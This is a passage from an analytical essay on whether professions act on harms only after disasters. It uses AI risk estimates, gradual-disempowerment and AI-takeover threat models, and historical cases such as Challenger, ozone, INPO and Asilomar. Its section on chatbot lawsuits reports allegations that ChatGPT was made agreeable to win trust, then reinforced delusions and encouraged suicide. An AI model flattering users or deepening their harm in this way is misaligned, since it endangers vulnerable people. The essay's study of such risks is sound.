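Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10 per cent. With mitigations, five were still above 10 per cent and none was below 5 per cent. For dangerous capabilities, p × r is nearly 0.1, about twenty times the value in the worked example. For a loss of exactly $100 billion, that value would justify spending more than $9 billion on precautions.

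These numbers are much weaker than Bethe's. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The values of r depend on how each expert pictured the scenarios, which were deliberately described only briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing where another imagined a few voluntary standards. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold. A $100 billion loss is far short of extinction, and forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

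The experts also gave most of the responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while they considered users and the public the most vulnerable. For a moral reckoning to include ownership, the developers would have to accept that responsibility themselves.

### Whether argument alone moves opinion

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls that he declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about debates but said that seeking the truth had not been his purpose.

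That March, Kestin and Soares (2026) had measured the effect of a gentler event, an hour-long discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports their surveys of the audience before and after the discussion. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

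Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

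So argument can change what people believe about a harm that nobody has seen, at least briefly. The people who knew least beforehand changed their minds most, as the less informed of the two imaginary physicists would have done after Hiroshima. But persuasive bad arguments would also work best on newcomers, so the survey cannot show whether the arguments were good. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was already far above the 5 per cent median among AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. The second survey took place straight after the event and contained no question about what people intended to do.

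## Gradual harms that no single event reveals

Survivors of an atomic explosion or an AI takeover would probably know that something terrible had happened. A gradual harm accumulates in small steps, none of which stands out as the disaster, so people can live through all of it without hearing news that changes their minds. Professions that change course only after visible disasters will respond late to sudden harms and may never respond to gradual ones.

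### Five per cent a year

Suppose a product injures 1,000 people this year, and 5 per cent more each year after that. The manufacturer investigates only when injuries rise by 10 per cent or more from one year to the next, because smaller changes are usually noise.

| Years from now | Injuries that year | Rise on the year before | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1,103 | 5% | 10.25% |
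| 10 | 1,629 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 2,653 | 5% | 165% |

The manufacturer never investigates, although after twenty years the number of injuries per year is about 2.65 times as large (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). Over those years the product injures about 14,700 more people than it would have if the number had stayed at 1,000 a year. An accident that injured 14,700 people in one day would be major news around the world.

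The problem is the comparison more than the threshold. A manufacturer who compared each year with the one two years earlier would see a rise of 10.25 per cent and investigate at the first opportunity. Real figures would also fluctuate, and one bad year might cross the threshold by chance, but the following year would then probably look like an improvement.

### Why nobody responds

The manufacturer's baseline shifts because each comparison starts from a year that was already worse than the one before. In 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly described the same problem among fisheries scientists, who tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Each generation therefore measured the decline from a lower point, even when its scientists were careful. Machine learning has grown so quickly that many of its researchers joined the field when computers could already hold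 a conversation, and they may find it hard to judge what has changed.

People can also remember the old standard and still get used to breaking it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and her main example was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers knew the seals were a problem and added a heat-resistant putty. They could examine the seals only after a flight. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

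Before the space shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. They did not have enough data to prove the flight was unsafe, and the company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. She found in the records that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake, not as misconduct. This explanation is more worrying than one that blames reckless managers, because an organisation cannot protect itself simply by hiring honest people. It is also hard to know what the managers should have concluded from the earlier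 flights, since every shuttle flew with some known flaws, and a harmless flaw looks the same as a dangerous one that has not yet caused an accident.

The Challenger disaster did not end the habit. NASA redesigned the joints, but in 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and another crew of seven died on the way home. Vaughan sat on the investigation board, whose findings were similar to those about Challenger. At a NASA lunch afterwards, a woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine.

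A harm can also have so many contributors that nobody seems responsible for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to notice, but together the thousand presses leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself.

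The same arithmetic applies to the dangerous product. If 5,000 people contributed equally to it, each one's share of the extra injuries is about three people. Few of them would think it trivial to injure three people, but nobody can identify the three. An engineer might offer a better excuse, that someone else would do the same work if he resigned. This may well be true. If so, resigning alone achieves little, but the engineers have a reason to act together.

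Each problem needs a different remedy. Old records would correct a shifting baseline, but NASA already had the records of its earlier flights and needed someone to judge them afresh. These two problems hinder a moral reckoning mostly by keeping people from believing there is a harm. Neither remedy would help with the problem of many hands, because all 5,000 people might agree exactly how large the harm is and still feel that someone else is responsible for it.

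### Two accounts of a slow AI catastrophe

Most arguments about catastrophic AI involve a sudden loss of control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, argue that humanity could lose its influence over its own future without one. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
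2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work, including the work of making decisions. It does not need to make any sudden leap in ability.
3. Competition rewards organisations that hand over more. A company that stops to let people check each decision loses business to one that doesn't.
4. People lose influence in each area. They earn less and make fewer economic decisions, AI produces more of what they read and watch, and governments depend on them less.
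5. These losses reinforce one another. People with little economic power, for example, find it harder to win the political fights that might restore it.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

No AI system has to seize power, and nobody has to want the result.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Both could end in human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event with one main cause, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's infrastructure in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. The disruptions spread and make one another worse, and society becomes less able to correct them. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes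 it to collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and riots and regional wars follow.

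Kasirzadeh's scenario contains a visible disaster, but it comes too late to be useful as a warning. Investigators could also blame the cyberattack and overlook the years of damage that made it fatal. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has no such event, so a researcher waiting for a disaster might never see one.

Both accounts describe what could happen but give little idea of how likely it is. The product example depends on somebody counting injuries, but nobody has an agreed measure of human influence or of society's ability to recover. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to find the early signs that a society is close to a critical threshold. She proposes separate bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

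### Time to correct mistakes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that slow harms give people time to deal with them. It argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. If everyone is losing power, everyone also has a strong reason to stop the process. The essay therefore recommends leaving most of the work until later and worrying first about sudden takeovers, which may leave no time to respond.

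It also argues that people probably wouldn't lose their economic power in the first place. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. The essay's rough estimate is that a future in which AI broadly does what its developers intend and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

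Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people, he argues, would notice, organise and fight back. But their opposition may not correct anything. Jedlička himself thinks that conflict started in anticipation of powerful AI could be more disruptive than the AI itself.

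The usual reply is that the ability to correct a harm may erode. Suppose courts and regulators can force the manufacturer to fix the dangerous product as long as injuries stay below 3,000 a year. If injuries start at 1,000 a year and grow by 5 per cent annually, courts and regulators have about 22 years to act. If the limit also falls by 3 per cent a year, they have about 14 years, and injuries will still be just under 2,000 a year when it becomes too late. If the limit instead rises by more than 5 per cent a year, injuries never reach it. A slow harm therefore leaves plenty of time only if the ability to correct it lasts.

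The essay predicts that AI will improve that ability, but several writers give reasons to expect the opposite. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, fake documents and videos make it harder to establish what has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens have less bargaining power when the state no longer needs their work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that information systems built to hold attention make brief, emotional issues look more urgent than slow, structural ones, so institutions work on the wrong problems. The paper calls this inevitable, which is too strong. Newspapers have always given more coverage to sudden events than to slow trends, and governments have still passed laws on pensions and air pollution.

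The objection seems strong against the prospect of everybody losing power, because the heads of governments and AI companies would presumably notice and object. It is much weaker against a version that the essay presents as more convincing, in which competition gradually disempowers most people while a small group of owners keeps control. The people with the most power to correct that outcome would have gained from it.

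### One death at a time

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show a harm that affects one person at a time, and a means of correcting it that still works. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. That November the Associated Press reported seven more suits alleging that the chatbot had driven people to suicide or delusions. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), and Florida became the first state to sue the company.

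Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but used the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old. By 1 December OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

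OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will add more, though no system can be perfect. In its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it also asks for policies that cover the whole AI industry and "not just one company". In August 2026, a year after the Raine suit, the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The request for common rules is reasonable, since other companies' chatbots may have similar faults, but it also spreads responsibility across many companies.

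The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the size of the harm. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of the 700 million people who use AI every week would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised that rate by 5 per cent, about 3,000 more people would die, scattered across many countries, and nobody could tell from the total which deaths chatbots had caused. Chatbots might also be preventing as many suicides as they cause, and the families of people who were saved have no reason to sue. Researchers could measure the net effect only by comparing large groups of users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

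Lawsuits help with the problem of many hands, because a complaint has to name a defendant. Coordinating 33 of them also makes it easier to see a pattern in what had been separate family tragedies. But courts need an identifiable victim, and nobody can sue over losing a tiny part of their political influence, so lawsuits would work badly against gradual disempowerment.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would damage the ozone layer. These gases were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.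 Nobody had observed any such loss, and the predicted harm was gradual, with each spray can contributing almost nothing to it.

People nevertheless began to act. Molina and Rowland called publicly for a ban, many American shoppers stopped buying aerosols, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson removed CFCs from its sprays in 1975. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer but did not require them to reduce CFCs.

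It was only in May 1985 that Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported what became known as the ozone hole. Spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded very low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

So a prediction alone had changed laws in several countries, which is good evidence that people can respond to gradual harm without a disaster. But the early restrictions dealt with the easiest part of the problem, spray cans, which had cheap substitutes. Refrigeration, foam and industrial cleaning went on using CFCs, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. The forecasts had also become less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent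 in 1984.

The hole showed that those forecasts had missed something important, because they had predicted slow thinning, not a sharp seasonal loss over Antarctica. It also gave the public a picture of the problem. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the hole had not driven the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. It is hard to believe that the hole had no effect on the politicians who approved the treaty, but Benedick's account fits the decision to halve CFC use rather than end it.

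The ozone hole had its clearest effect after measurements linked it to chlorine. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000. The hole probably contributed most by turning a partial cut into a complete phase-out. It had no known victims at the time, so it was closer to a warning than to a visible disaster.

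The ozone problem was easier than most gradual harms because scientists could measure ozone and knew from theory what to look for, and a fairly small number of companies made the gases. AI also has only a few leading developers, but researchers have neither an agreed theory of gradual disempowerment nor a way to measure it. The ozone warning also came from two academics who had not made CFCs. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its products were harmful, but for more than a decade it held that the evidence was not good enough.

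## Whether professions change course only after disasters

The claim that professions change only after disasters can be tested by whether people change their own work. Several countries banned CFC sprays because of a prediction, which shows that people sometimes act before a disaster, but this is a weaker test because the two chemists who gave the warning had never made CFCs. Of the eight cases in the table, change followed a disaster in three, scientists held back before their work had hurt anyone in two, and the other three are mixed.

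| Group | Case | What people knew beforehand | What triggered change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After disaster | Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Experimenting on people without consent was wrong | The trial of Nazi doctors | Ten written principles, with little early effect elsewhere |
| After disaster | US drug law, 1962 | Companies could sell drugs without proving that they worked | Birth defects from thalidomide, mostly outside the US | Companies had to prove that new drugs worked |
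| After disaster | Inspection of US nuclear plants, 1979 | The same kind of valve had failed in 1977 | The accident at Three Mile Island | Operators began inspecting one another's plants |
| Before harm | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Harm was possible, but nobody had observed any | A planned experiment and a new technique | A voluntary pause, then containment rules |
| Before harm | Mirror-image bacteria, from 2024 | Harm was possible, but no such organism existed | Scientists' own study of the danger | Researchers gave up the goal, and some funders refused to pay for it |
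| Mixed | Making pathogens more dangerous, from 2012 | Germs sometimes escape from laboratories | Flu experiments, laboratory accidents and COVID-19 | Several pauses and sets of rules |
| Mixed | Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists had warned against it | The birth of edited twins in 2018 | Prison for the scientist and a stricter Chinese law |
| Mixed | German guidelines on experiments, 1931 | Doctors had used patients without consent | Press criticism and a vaccine disaster | Rules on consent, which did not prevent the Nazi crimes |

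### Medicine after Nuremberg and thalidomide

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, of crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Doctors had frozen prisoners, starved them of oxygen and infected them with malaria and typhus. The judges set out ten principles for experiments on people, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Another requires the researcher to stop if the experiment seems likely to injure or kill.

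The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi medical crimes, had little effect on doctors elsewhere, who thought those crimes had nothing to do with them. Jay Katz, an American psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, later said that his colleagues had thought it a good code for barbarians but unnecessary for ordinary doctors. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 ethically doubtful studies, most of them American. That year the US government began to require committees to review the experiments it paid for. Congress put such review into law in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors in Alabama had left about 400 Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

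Thalidomide led to change much faster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It damaged around 10,000 children before birth, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence.

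Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over high prices and exaggerated claims, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. In July *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and in October Congress passed a version of the bill. The new law required companies to prove that a new drug worked and, in most cases, to get consent from people who took it in trials. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. The disaster helped pass a law that Kefauver had designed largely for other problems.

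### Three Mile Island and INPO

Judges and politicians wrote those rules. The nuclear case is a better test of the claim that professions change only after disasters, because the people who ran the plants changed their own daily work.

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation got out, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The accident was therefore closer to a near miss than to a visible disaster, although it badly frightened the public and the owners lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months.

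Engineers had already seen most of what went wrong at Three Mile Island in March 1979. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was undamaged because it was running at low power. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core. The company had still not passed new instructions on to the operators when the accident happened thirteen months later.

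After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Before the accident, each company had run its plants without much regard for the others. Afterwards, their executives understood that one careless operator could cause all of them to lose their plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study of INPO and the first detailed one, takes its title from this shared danger.

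By 2010 INPO was inspecting each American nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's records and two weeks on site. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other companies in the industry. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff handled mistakes. They avoided checklists because they did not want plants to focus only on satisfying a list.

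INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Executives sometimes lent staff to a company that was doing badly. Plants with good grades also paid less for insurance. This made executives accept some responsibility for reactors they did not own, a kind of shared responsibility that professions rarely organise in addition to regulating conduct.

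INPO took years to gain this authority. According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, some members challenged it during its first five years, and it was stronger afterward. The decisive case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, and some operators were sleeping on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, did not order a shutdown until 1987. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Its criticism evidently had much more effect when a regulator could also keep the plant closed.

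American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 per cent by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the government had tightened its rules too, and owners make more money from a plant that runs all year. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces any strong safety culture in the industry to protesters who had taught themselves enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. On that account, pressure for change predated the accident, which then opened the industry to much wider scrutiny.

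The effect of the accident may also fade as people who remember it retire. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than the commission's own. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first company developing an advanced reactor to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

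Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are hostages of one another too, and could copy the nuclear industry before an accident forces them to. They do seem to share a danger, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all. But nuclear companies shared a similar danger before 1979 and did little about it. They also had advantages that AI companies lack. Most were local monopolies that could share methods without losing customers, they needed a government licence, and they ran a small number of reactor designs. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its work for two weeks would give away much of what it sells.

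### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning an experiment at Stanford with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to join its DNA to other DNA and put the combination, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a biologist teaching there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour-causing genes among people. Berg consulted colleagues, found that nobody could rule this out, and put off the experiment.

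In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to do it. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference that June voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two kinds of experiment:

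1. giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
2. joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

In July 1974, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could replicate in bacteria. It also urged caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and called for an international meeting. The letter acknowledged that its concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risks, because hardly any data existed. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory deferred the experiments until the meeting seven months later.

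About 140 people came to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited some lawyers and journalists. For three days the scientists disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA research was and whether anyone should restrict it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some of the experiments, now wanted to end the pause.

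Two things helped the participants agree. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so safety would not depend entirely on careful technicians. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists and their universities might be liable if an experiment hurt somebody. The next day the participants approved, with few votes against, a plan to restart most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

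The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment depended on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, scientists could choose between a more secure laboratory and a weaker bacterium. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama needed about a year to make the first approved weak strain. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH grants, but private companies followed them voluntarily.

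The NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Researchers had learned that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. When they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, it was far less infectious than the virus itself. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA, so it is impossible to say that the pause prevented a disaster. Watson later called the pause a mistake. But scientists had changed their conduct before any harm, which refutes the claim that professions never change course before a disaster.

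Critics of Asilomar mainly complain that the organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. The omission of weapons looks serious in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret programme that used the new genetics to make better weapons. But a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement in the conference's four days, and the biologists there had no influence over Soviet generals.

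The other complaint is that scientists regulated themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that they alone had decided to begin and end the pause. The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say only in 1976, when the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A board of local residents, including a nurse and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, studied the question and let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. This sensible compromise suggests that the organisers of Asilomar could have trusted outsiders more.

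### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

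In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which they feared could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they do not believe anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. One signatory, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had held a government grant for such work. In this case scientists gave up their research before the organism existed, because they judged the harm likely enough to matter and accepted that their own work could lead to it.

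By late 2026 institutions had begun to support them. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium on mirror cells and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund attempts to make mirror organisms. In July the White House's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) included mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy notes that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), no government has yet passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether to ban the research at this stage.

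Holding back from making mirror life may become harder. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) says that scientists might be able to make it in ten to thirty years. Mirror proteins, meanwhile, could make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. The UN's scientific advisory board, quoted in Science Focus, concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", because laboratories have already built several of the parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, as a step towards stronger government action. Scientists give up very little by holding back now, because nobody could make a mirror bacterium this year anyway. Their restraint would mean more if it lasted until making one became possible.

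### Three mixed cases

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, often to learn how a dangerous strain might arise in nature. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported separately that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding some of the experiments. It allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review system.

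COVID-19 led to much stricter rules, even though scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu reports that 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The July 2026 policy goes further and bars federal money for research with any of seven kinds of result, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist medicine, if the result could seriously harm society.

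In a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too tight. Flu researchers restrained themselves before any known harm, but they never agreed on which experiments to give up. The strictest rules followed a disaster that their field may have had no part in, and some people who wanted rules dislike the result.

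Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that any descendants can inherit. In March 2015 two groups of scientists, one of which included Berg, warned against using it to make babies. An international summit that December concluded that doing so would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born a few weeks earlier from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some had advised him against them, but none had warned the public.

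A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The 2015 warnings probably influenced most researchers, since many had the skills to produce edited babies and only He is known to have done so at that time. But persuading nearly all members of a profession is not enough if one experiment can do the harm.

The German guidelines of February 1931 required doctors to obtain consent for experiments and for most new treatments, and forbade them to take advantage of a patient's poverty. Newspapers and Julius Moses, a doctor who sat in parliament, had been attacking hospitals for using patients as guinea pigs. Then, in 1930, more than 70 babies in Lübeck died after receiving a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine. Officials had started discussing new rules before the deaths, so the guidelines were only partly a response to the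 disaster.

The Nazi government never formally withdrew these guidelines, so German doctors had a written rule against the experiments at Dachau and Auschwitz years before carrying them out. The guidelines had little force as law and could not protect prisoners whom the state had placed outside the law. A profession can write down the right principle before a catastrophe and still take part in it, so a written rule is weak evidence that conduct has changed.

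### What disasters do to politics

Eight cases cannot show how often disasters lead to change. Researchers have studied this more systematically for governments than for professions. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls an event a focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. A warning shot can therefore be a focusing event even if it hurts few people.

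In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland examined what witnesses told Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention usually rose after a large event, but the effect depended heavily on who was ready to use that attention. Engineers and earth scientists had worked for years on proposals to reduce earthquake damage and promoted them after each big earthquake. No comparable group of experts promoted proposals after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Kefauver's drug bill fits this pattern, since he had been preparing it for years before thalidomide made it popular.

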